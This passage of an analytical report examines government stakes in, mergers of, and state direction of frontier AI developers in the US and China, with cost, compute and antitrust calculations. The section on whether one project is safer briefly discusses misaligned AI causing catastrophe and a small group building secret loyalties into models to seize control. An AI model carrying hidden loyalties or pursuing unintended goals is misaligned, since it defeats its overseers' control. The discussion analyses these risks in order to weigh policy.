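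The tax could discourage newcomers, even though it would not take chips or cash from the companies. It would apply to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales, including new ones, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). For example, a start-up with a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $100 billion has an expected value of $10 billion without the tax but $5 billion with it, because the public would take half. Some investors would fund the start-up at the higher value but not at the lower one. The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

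In an interview on 28 September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier developers, but he was open to the government taking stakes in them. Asked why it didn't take shares as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

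The government acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, without specific approval from Congress, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. But the Intel deal mostly turned grants the company was already due to receive into shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable grants to convert, so they would have to give the government shares or sell it shares. Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and are likely to investigate the existing stakes.

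### What a full purchase would cost

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion a few months later. OpenAI has since sought money at $1.4 trillion. At these valuations, the two companies together would cost:

| Share bought | OpenAI at $852 billion | OpenAI at $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $91 billion | $118 billion |
| 51% | $927 billion | $1.2 trillion |
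| 100% | $1.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

If shareholders demanded 30 percent more than the higher valuation, a full purchase would cost about $3.1 trillion, compared with annual federal spending of roughly $7 trillion. Anthropic's valuation predates its stock-market debut, so the current price could be quite different.

Even this purchase would leave out Google, which had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in October. Google's AI work has no separate market price, and to buy it the government would have to split it from the search and cloud businesses that share its chips and data. A golden share or an export order costs almost nothing by comparison, which is a strong reason to expect the government to control developers without buying them.

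### Would a part-owner favour one developer?

A government that owns shares in AI developers gains when they grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. The relative size of the government's stakes would partly determine whether it protects every developer or favours one.

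Suppose a federal contract adds $1 billion to the value of whichever company wins it. If the government owns 5 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it gains $50 million either way and has no financial reason to prefer one. If it owns 10 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of Anthropic, it gains $80 million more by choosing OpenAI. If it owns 5 percent of both but nothing of a new competitor, it gains more by choosing either of them, so equal stakes would protect the existing developers at the expense of new ones.

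A government that owned shares in every developer might also want them to compete less, since price wars reduce their combined profits. It could therefore be more favorable to a merger between them. If its shares were nonvoting, it couldn't use them to push for a merger, but it would still have a financial interest in one.

These sums are tiny next to the federal budget, so politics would probably matter more than money. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer as a way to avoid attacks from Trump. If OpenAI gave the government a 5 percent stake and Anthropic refused to, the government would have both a financial and a political reason to favour OpenAI. This is a realistic danger because OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have offered a stake.

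Trump is also considering a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues against it because Nvidia doesn't need help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). A stake in Nvidia would give the government less reason to choose between developers, since Nvidia sells chips to most of them. But the government would also profit from chip sales to China, which could weaken its commitment to export controls.

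### The argument over public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to rescue them as public agencies, with national laboratories developing the models and public utilities running the data centres. They argue that the models could then serve the public instead of shareholders and advertisers.

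A collapse would solve the problem of price but not the problem of staff, and it had not happened by December. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service, and they say employees who objected could move to any private developer that could still afford to pay them more. Google probably could, because it has other sources of income. Nationalization on these terms might strengthen Google and leave the public with two developers that could no longer keep up. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, but none is close to the frontier.

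In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued for nationalization on grounds of danger rather than money. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not own. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. His distrust of companies that write their own rules is reasonable. But the government can stop a dangerous release without owning the developer, and as owner it would have to regulate itself.

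In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership. He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many companies try them, and that a government with a stake would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He would rather use broad taxes to share the wealth and general regulations to reduce the risks. His argument about markets is a good one against the government running the developers, but a weaker one against a small nonvoting stake in each, which requires no such choices. Advocates of public ownership can also reply that only three American companies shared the lead in late 2026, which means that few ideas are tried at the frontier even now.

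Public ownership could reduce that number further, depending on the government's goals. Schneier and Sanders object to the waste of "dueling training runs" and want scientific cooperation instead of competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training separate models to save money, the United States would have one fewer model lineage, even if they remained separate agencies.

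## Proposals to merge US developers into one national project

A merger is the most direct way for a government to reduce the number of frontier developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained a single line of models together, the number would fall by two, whoever owned the models. Since 2024, several people have predicted or proposed something like this, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

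### What the proposals would combine

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thinks a joint venture between the developers, cloud companies and the government is more likely than literal nationalization. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

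Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't stop China from stealing their models, that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competition would push developers to neglect safety. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also stresses espionage and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer.

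No merger was under way in early December 2026, and President Trump had said in September that he would not nationalize the developers. The forecast's deadline is still two years away. Aschenbrenner expects rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers even without a government project, so on his view a merger would reduce their number by only one or two.

The most official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. The commission offered no specific funding plans, according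 to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

Despite the name, the commission did not propose a merger. Contracts with several companies could even help a weaker developer stay in business. The number of developers would fall only if the government gave most of the contracts and priority orders to one company.

The closest thing to a national AI project today is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but only directs the Energy Department to build a scientific research platform with government supercomputers, federal data and AI agents that test hypotheses. The Department of Energy (2025) wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

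Genesis uses private developers' models but leaves the developers separate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that a Senate draft for 2027 would provide at most about $468 million in public money, a third of the cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s. The platform will train some specialised scientific models, but these would not make the Energy Department a frontier developer.

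| Plan | Chips | Staff | Model weights | Legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Pooled, plus a new trillion-dollar cluster | A few hundred researchers at a secure site | Held by the project under government security | Probably a joint venture |
| Commission's recommendation | Priority for the programme's orders | Not specified | Not specified | Separate companies under contract |
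| Genesis Mission | Government supercomputers and donated credits | Stay with their employers | Companies keep their own and share access | Separate companies in a consortium |

### How a merger would work

The government would first need the authority to stop developers from training frontier models separately. No existing law clearly lets a president take over a whole developer, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the president might instead use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much compute for one project that no other company could train a frontier model. The other companies would keep their owners. It is uncertain whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

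Compensation depends on whether the owners agree. If they do, the companies can merge by exchanging shares, and the government needs little cash. At the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI has sought and Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, OpenAI's shareholders would own 59 percent of the combined company and Anthropic's 41 percent. If the owners refuse, the government must pay market value for whatever it takes. It could also rent the chips. At $2 per H100-hour, the compute OpenAI had in 2025 would cost:

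1.7 million × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $30 billion a year

That is about 1 percent of the estimated $3.1 trillion cost of buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright.

Pooling the companies' data centres is harder than signing the contracts. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which takes longer between distant sites. The companies also use different chips. Google trains on chips it designs itself, while Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The project would have to adapt its software to every type of chip or give each site a different job, such as the main training run, experiments or serving customers.

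The project would then choose a single training programme. Someone would have to decide which company's data, model design and methods to keep, and the other teams would join that work or leave. This step would reduce the number of frontier developers, because development of the other companies' models would end. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to reject a new training run. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, and both could order an emergency pause.

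ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could stay on sale, but they would compete with the project for chips. Aschenbrenner expects national security to come first and the companies to develop civilian products later, much as Boeing used its work on military bombers to build the 707 airliner. Until then, the companies might have only ageing models to sell. Customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models unless the project licensed its newer models to the companies.

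### What the pooled compute would buy

A national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The figure lies between two estimates:

- If the project spent 0.8 percent of American GDP each year for three years, as the Apollo programme did at its peak, it would have about $244 billion a year. The chips it could buy would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.
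- If Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, American companies would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Together these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

The 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible, because energy companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government could give the project priority. They are less sure about time, since a developer needs many experiments and trial runs before such a large increase in scale. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

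The chip estimate still looks reasonable, because Nvidia should make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone. But Apollo-scale spending no longer looks exceptional, since Alphabet began 2026 planning to spend about $180 billion on capital projects, three quarters of the Apollo figure. Public money would therefore add less than it might have before, and more of the gain would have to come from pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest developer, equal to about a year of normal growth.

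A simple case shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that three equal developers pool their compute and train one model three times as large as any of them could train alone. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the merger brings the larger run forward by:

12 × ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 8 months

The gain shrinks as the growth rate rises, from 9.5 months at fourfold annual growth to 7.4 months at sixfold, the two ends of Epoch's range. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's total compute will grow only 3.4-fold a year, which would make the gain almost 11 months. If the project could use only half of the pooled chips in a single run, the model would be 1.5 times as large and the gain at fivefold growth would fall to three months.

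Eight months of compute growth is also less than eight months of progress, because training methods would have improved in that time too. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a cap, tripling the compute is worth only about five months of progress. The merger provides this gain only once. If reorganising delayed the work by five months, the project would gain nothing unless it also combined the companies' unpublished methods.

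Extending the leader's lead by even five months could greatly reduce the number of frontier developers. In June 2026 at least seven developers were within nine months of the leader. If a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had put the leader five months further ahead, Meta would have been almost 11 months behind and Alibaba almost 12, leaving the merged project as the only frontier developer in the world. This calculation is rough because the three companies were not equal in June.

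### Would one project be safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. It uses "centralized project" to mean that only one organisation does pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data.

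A merger would end the race between American companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. The benefit may be smaller than it seems, because governments could regulate the race instead and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition also has advantages, since companies examine each other's systems and may try to look more responsible than their rivals.

A merger's effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled compute could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But a single project might be bureaucratic and less innovative, and China might speed up its own development or try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

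Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any company does now, and it would work more closely with the government. It would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to the public. A small group could more easily build secret loyalties into the models and use them to seize control of the country. Congress could write checks and balances into the project, but a powerful project might later ignore them, whereas a company has to respond to competitors to survive.

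The Fable 5 dispute shows how separate developers can check claims about AI. Anthropic could test the government's concern by comparing its model with OpenAI's and Moonshot's. If every American developer had belonged to one project, only foreign models would have been available for comparison.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money and government help to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several projects, but critics reply that thieves need to break into only one. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's weights, but only a 33 percent chance with each of three separate projects. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one project loses its weights is 1 − 0.67^3, or 70 percent.

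Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably net bad because it concentrates power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on their view that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is less likely to cause a catastrophe than many in the field think. They put the risk below 10 percent. Someone who thinks it is much higher could accept more concentrated power in return for fewer competing developers.

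The strongest objection takes this risk as its starting point. Each separate AGI project is another chance to build a misaligned system, and one such system could be enough for a catastrophe if attacking humanity is easier than defending it. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, three projects would have a combined chance of:

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14 percent

On this argument, having an aligned system first gives little protection if another developer builds a misaligned one a few months later.

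Davidson replied that one good project can also help the rest. It might find and share a way to align advanced AI, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates dangerous goals. More projects mean more attempts at a solution, and a misaligned system may do less harm if powerful aligned ones also exist. The critic doubted that companies would give away such valuable research. Davidson accepted that fewer projects could be better once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

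The 14 percent figure is probably too high for developers that use similar methods, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A merger also wouldn't limit the risk to one attempt, since the single project would keep training new models. How carefully it tested each model could matter as much as the number of other projects.

### Why one project is not inevitable

Some people argue that a merger will happen anyway, so it is better to plan a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson reject three reasons for thinking so.

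One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If AGI earned $250 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two developers that split the sales equally would each earn $125 billion, enough to cover their own training. This reply is weaker if competition between the two pushes prices down, because they would then have less revenue to split.

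The leader could also use AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that governments could supervise the leader, require it to sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or require it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, those models would be about ten months behind. Buyers could limit how far they fell behind this way, but they would still have no model lineage of their own.

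The government will want more control for the sake of national security, but it can get this through contracts and partnerships without merging developers. Events in 2026 support this, since the government delayed or withdrew models from both Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving them as competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise in which a single project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and many companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and the project could not use its models to dominate other markets. But there would be only one frontier developer, and a hidden flaw in its base model could reach every company's products.

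Dividing training between the project and the companies may become harder. AI 2027 predicts that leading companies will shift compute from pre-training to later stages of training. If the companies did most of the later training, they could start racing each other again, but if the project did it, they would have little left to do except sell the finished model.

### Antitrust law

The leading developers could not easily merge on their own. The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Federal regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Under guidelines from 2023, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this total by more than 100 points to above 1,800. If three developers each had a third of the market, a merger would change it from:

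3 × 33.3^2 ≈ 3,300 to 100^2 = 10,000

The real increase would be smaller because Meta, xAI and foreign developers also have customers, but a merger of the three leaders would almost certainly exceed the limit.

A friendly administration could decide not to sue, but states could still sue. A group of states sued in 2019 to block T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint and went to trial even after the Justice Department approved the deal, though they lost. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices just because federal officials had knowingly tolerated it. A federally owned project would avoid most of these problems, because the antitrust laws don't apply to the federal government.

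Agreements between developers to slow down come under the Sherman Act, which bans competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A company can legally slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next large training run, but it takes on legal risk if it makes the delay conditional on its competitors doing the same.

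The government could protect cooperating developers from antitrust law in several ways. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which forms of safety cooperation the law allows, but such guidance would not bind the courts. The Defense Production Act already provides a narrow exemption for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, provided the attorney general first finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this exemption in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It might cover joint safety tests or a temporary slowdown, but it isn't designed for a permanent merger.

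Congress could also pass a new antitrust exemption. If it covered only agreements on safety and timing, companies could slow down together and remain separate. If it also covered mergers, it would remove one of the main obstacles to a single private developer.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first, which could end one line of frontier models without a merger. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, and while three companies share the lead, it can easily argue that none is far enough ahead. It could legally choose on its own to stop training new models, but if it negotiated the terms with Google or Anthropic, the courts might treat the deal as an illegal agreement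 between competitors.

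## Chinese state direction of AI developers

The Chinese government can influence AI developers without owning or merging them. It can pay them, supply or withhold chips, buy their products and tell their executives what it wants. Some of these tools support many developers and others favour a few, partly because cities and ministries use them for different purposes.

| Tool | Who mainly uses it | Likely effect on the number of developers |
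|---|---|---|
| Plans and targets | Central government | Small; they mostly create demand |
| Compute vouchers | City governments | Up, among small developers |
| State data centres | Both levels | Depends on who gets the chips |
| Investment funds | Both levels | Up if cities back rivals, down if the largest funds back one company |
| Purchases by state-owned enterprises | Both levels | Favours established suppliers |
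| Party organisations and small state shareholdings | Party and regulators | None by themselves |
| Informal instruction | Ministries and regulators | Either way |

### How the tools work

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Companies can meet these targets with models well behind the frontier. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the plan also contains targets linked to AGI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Beijing cares less about AGI than Washington does and more about economic and industrial uses.

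According to The Cairo Review, China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases and leasing of computing power, and for a national system to monitor and dispatch it. Such a system can send work to data centres with spare capacity. In a crisis, officials could also use it to give one developer priority.

China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), which is a weak source. If the ministry counts sixteen-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 10 million H100s. China's estimated stock at the end of 2026 is 2.9 million, so the stock would have to grow by only about 36 percent a year to meet the target.

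A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for rented computing power. In July 2025, Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $84 million). Even if one company could use them all, they would cover only 6 percent of the $1.4 billion cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s. Vouchers help start-ups run experiments but can't turn them into frontier developers.

State-owned enterprises can be steady customers for a developer, but they may not bring in much money. Anyone can run DeepSeek's open-weight models without paying DeepSeek. Zhipu earned about 85 percent of its 2024 revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, which suits government bodies and state companies. Its revenue that year was only about 312 million yuan ($43 million), according to its listing prospectus.

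The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members. These organisations pass on official priorities, but there is little public evidence of how much they affect research at AI developers. A small shareholding can give the state a more formal role. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

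Officials often give instructions in private before they write rules. In the summer of 2026 they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). Draft export controls followed in October. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says they would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, but would exempt technology already in the public domain.

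### What became of the "national team"

China has named AI champions before. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu to lead work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on city management, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. It added the computer-vision company SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei, Xiaomi, Megvii and Yitu. Each member of this "national team" was supposed to build a platform that other companies in its field could use.

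The list poorly predicted which companies would later reach the frontier. Of the four Chinese developers within twelve months of the leader in June 2026, only Alibaba had been on it. Zhipu started in 2019 but was never included, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist. Two companies on the list, the computer vision specialists Megvii and Yitu, abandoned plans to go public in Shanghai.

This test is slightly unfair because the ministry was choosing leaders in particular uses of AI before large language models became important. But it shows that naming a company a champion doesn't by itself keep others out. The national team had no exclusive right to chips or customers. A champion named today could harm its competitors much more if it also received a large share of China's scarce chips.

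Officials and commentators now apply the label "national champion" widely. *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* (Kam, 2026) describes start-ups that China is positioning as champions, valued for helping to build a complete domestic AI industry.

### State money in the leading developers

DeepSeek long relied on its founder's hedge fund and first took outside money in 2026, to pay for compute and better employee benefits. In June it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including roughly 20 billion yuan from the founder, Liang Wenfeng. China's national AI investment fund had planned to lead the round but invested only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

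The fund was the only outside investor to keep its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports. Its stake is tiny, however. It paid about 980 million yuan, and a stock-exchange filing described in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* implies that DeepSeek was worth 351 billion yuan:

0.98 billion / 351 billion ≈ 0.3 percent

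The state contributed far more to the second round in October, which raised 105.5 billion yuan. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, a Taiwanese summary of a report by The Information, says investors with state backgrounds provided 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round. Over both rounds their share was:

(0.02 × 51 + 0.27 × 105.5) / 156.5 ≈ 19 percent

That is about $4.4 billion, more than the South Korean government planned to invest in its frontier programme. But the new investors received no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they disliked this arrangement, and that DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate.

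In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put at least 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. WireScreen (2026), a company that analyses Chinese business records, traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, including the national pension fund with 7.4 percent. None of them appears on the share register, because they invested through funds and partnerships.

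These holdings don't show that the state controls Moonshot. American public pension funds also own parts of start-ups through venture funds, and they don't choose which models the start-ups train. Eighteen government bodies could act together if Beijing told them to, but officials could probably direct the company more quickly by calling its founder.

Private companies are also funding their competitors. Tencent and Alibaba both train their own models, but according to WireScreen, Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Tencent has also put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek. Shared investors could make a later merger easier, but for now their money helps the developers survive as separate companies.

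Stock listings provide another source of money. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that Zhipu plans to fund its work on AGI with a further listing in mainland China. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. Mainland listings need official approval, so the state could favour a champion by delaying its competitors' applications, though there is no sign yet that it is doing so.

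### Local rivals and central complaints

A mayor who attracts an AI company can gain jobs, tax revenue and credit with superiors. The mayor cares little whether another city already has a similar company. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to PitchBook figures in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an Indonesian report. The median AI deal in 2026 was only $7.4 million, so most of this money does not pay for frontier training.

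National leaders have complained about the duplication. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies. In July Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. At a briefing in August, the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, warned against disorderly competition in AI. But it also promised more support for private "dark horses" at that briefing, according to Fortune (2025). The term probably refers to start-ups like DeepSeek.

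Beijing wants less waste but doesn't want to miss the next DeepSeek. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares AI with solar panels and electric vehicles, which the state also built up by funding new companies. Many companies in those industries failed, but several large competitors survived. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years. Wang thinks the closures may be a sign of industrial policy at work, though many Chinese financiers see a bubble.

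New developers are still entering the field. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) compares three recent entrants from other industries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Gul argues that having dozens of developers protects China, because it would stay at the frontier even if one or two failed. This is true of China's AI industry as a whole, but most of those developers are well behind the frontier.

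Chip supply could limit the number of frontier developers more than funding does. DeepSeek's two rounds raised about $23 billion, which would buy about 700,000 H100-equivalents at $33,000 each, the price in South Korea's budget. But nobody can legally sell DeepSeek that many American chips, and Huawei can't make enough of its own fast enough. Whoever allocates the available chips therefore has more influence over the number of frontier developers than a city with an investment fund does.

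So far the central government has not used this influence to create one champion. When it let some H200s into the mainland in 2026, they went to several large internet companies. RAND calls China's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient.

### Why Beijing may not need to nationalize

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to seize a developer because it already has many ways to steer one. Officials can require a company to register its models, direct state-owned enterprises to work with it, or control its access to compute. In this arrangement, which the article calls a "strategic exoskeleton", the state builds the data centres, sets the standards and organises the buyers, while developers remain formally independent.

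A takeover could also lead a Chinese developer's best researchers to leave, as it could at an American one. Travel limits can keep researchers in China but can't make them work well for a company they dislike. Those who stay might spend more time reporting to officials and less on new models, and extra chips from the state might not make up for these losses. Chinese policy documents stress pay, support for private firms and movement between companies and research institutes, which suggests that officials know the risk.

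China's treatment of Ant Group, a financial technology company, suggests that the state can force a powerful company to change without running it. Regulators stopped Ant's stock listing in November 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, but the state did not take ownership.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider a harder line under any of five conditions:

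- A developer becomes strategically indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- An American or allied developer reaches a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
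- The state loses control of compute, for example because developers rely on foreign data centres.

The first condition is unlikely while China has several similar developers, because officials could turn to another one. The fifth was already partly met, since Chinese companies trained models on chips rented abroad. The US government's November rule should reduce their dependence on those chips, but it also makes chips scarcer, which makes the third condition more likely.

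The fourth seems the most likely to matter soon. By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers had not matched the cyber ability of the leading American models. Beijing responded with talks on foreign access and draft export controls. The Cairo Review expects measures like these before any seizure, along with mandatory government access to models, party officials placed deeper inside companies and direct control over who gets compute.

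### Are these companies already state-controlled?

Many people in Washington think the Chinese state effectively controls the country's AI developers. They point to a 2017 law that requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, to Communist Party organisations inside companies, and to Beijing's power to punish executives. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, partly because government use might send sensitive data to China. The order became public in October without the evidence behind it, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026).

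The Cairo Review accepts that Beijing can make a private company act like a national asset, and few people doubt that DeepSeek would have to obey a direct order in wartime. The two views differ mainly over whether officials already make DeepSeek's important decisions. The Cairo Review sees no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, whereas the US government cited military work when it put Zhipu on the Entity List.

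Several kinds of evidence could help settle the question:

| Question | If the state only steers | If the state controls | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the research plan? | Founders and researchers | Officials | DeepSeek's founder kept control, but private instructions could remain secret |
| Who gets scarce chips? | Companies that can pay or make a deal | Companies that a ministry selects | Mixed: Beijing restricts imports, while companies choose among Chinese suppliers |
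| Can a company refuse a request? | Sometimes, without punishment | Almost never | DeepSeek set funding terms that some state investors rejected |
| Do competitors share secret methods? | Only if they want to | When officials tell them to | No known order to share |

DeepSeek's work with Huawei is ambiguous evidence of how much the Chinese state directs AI developers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips. When the attempt ran into technical problems, the company trained the model on Nvidia's chips and used Huawei's only to run it. Official encouragement clearly influenced DeepSeek, but it did not determine which chips the company used for training.

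DeepSeek has since tried again and is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. It now has a commercial reason to do so, because American chips are hard to obtain. The strongest evidence of state control would be an order that hurt the company, such as one to give its chips or unpublished methods to a competitor.

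The evidence suggests that the Chinese government steers AI companies rather than controlling them, at least in daily research decisions. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, also describes a government that is still working out how to control its AI companies. Whether the government steers or controls them doesn't affect the number of developers, as long as each company keeps training its own models.

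### Reports of a merger or a favoured developer

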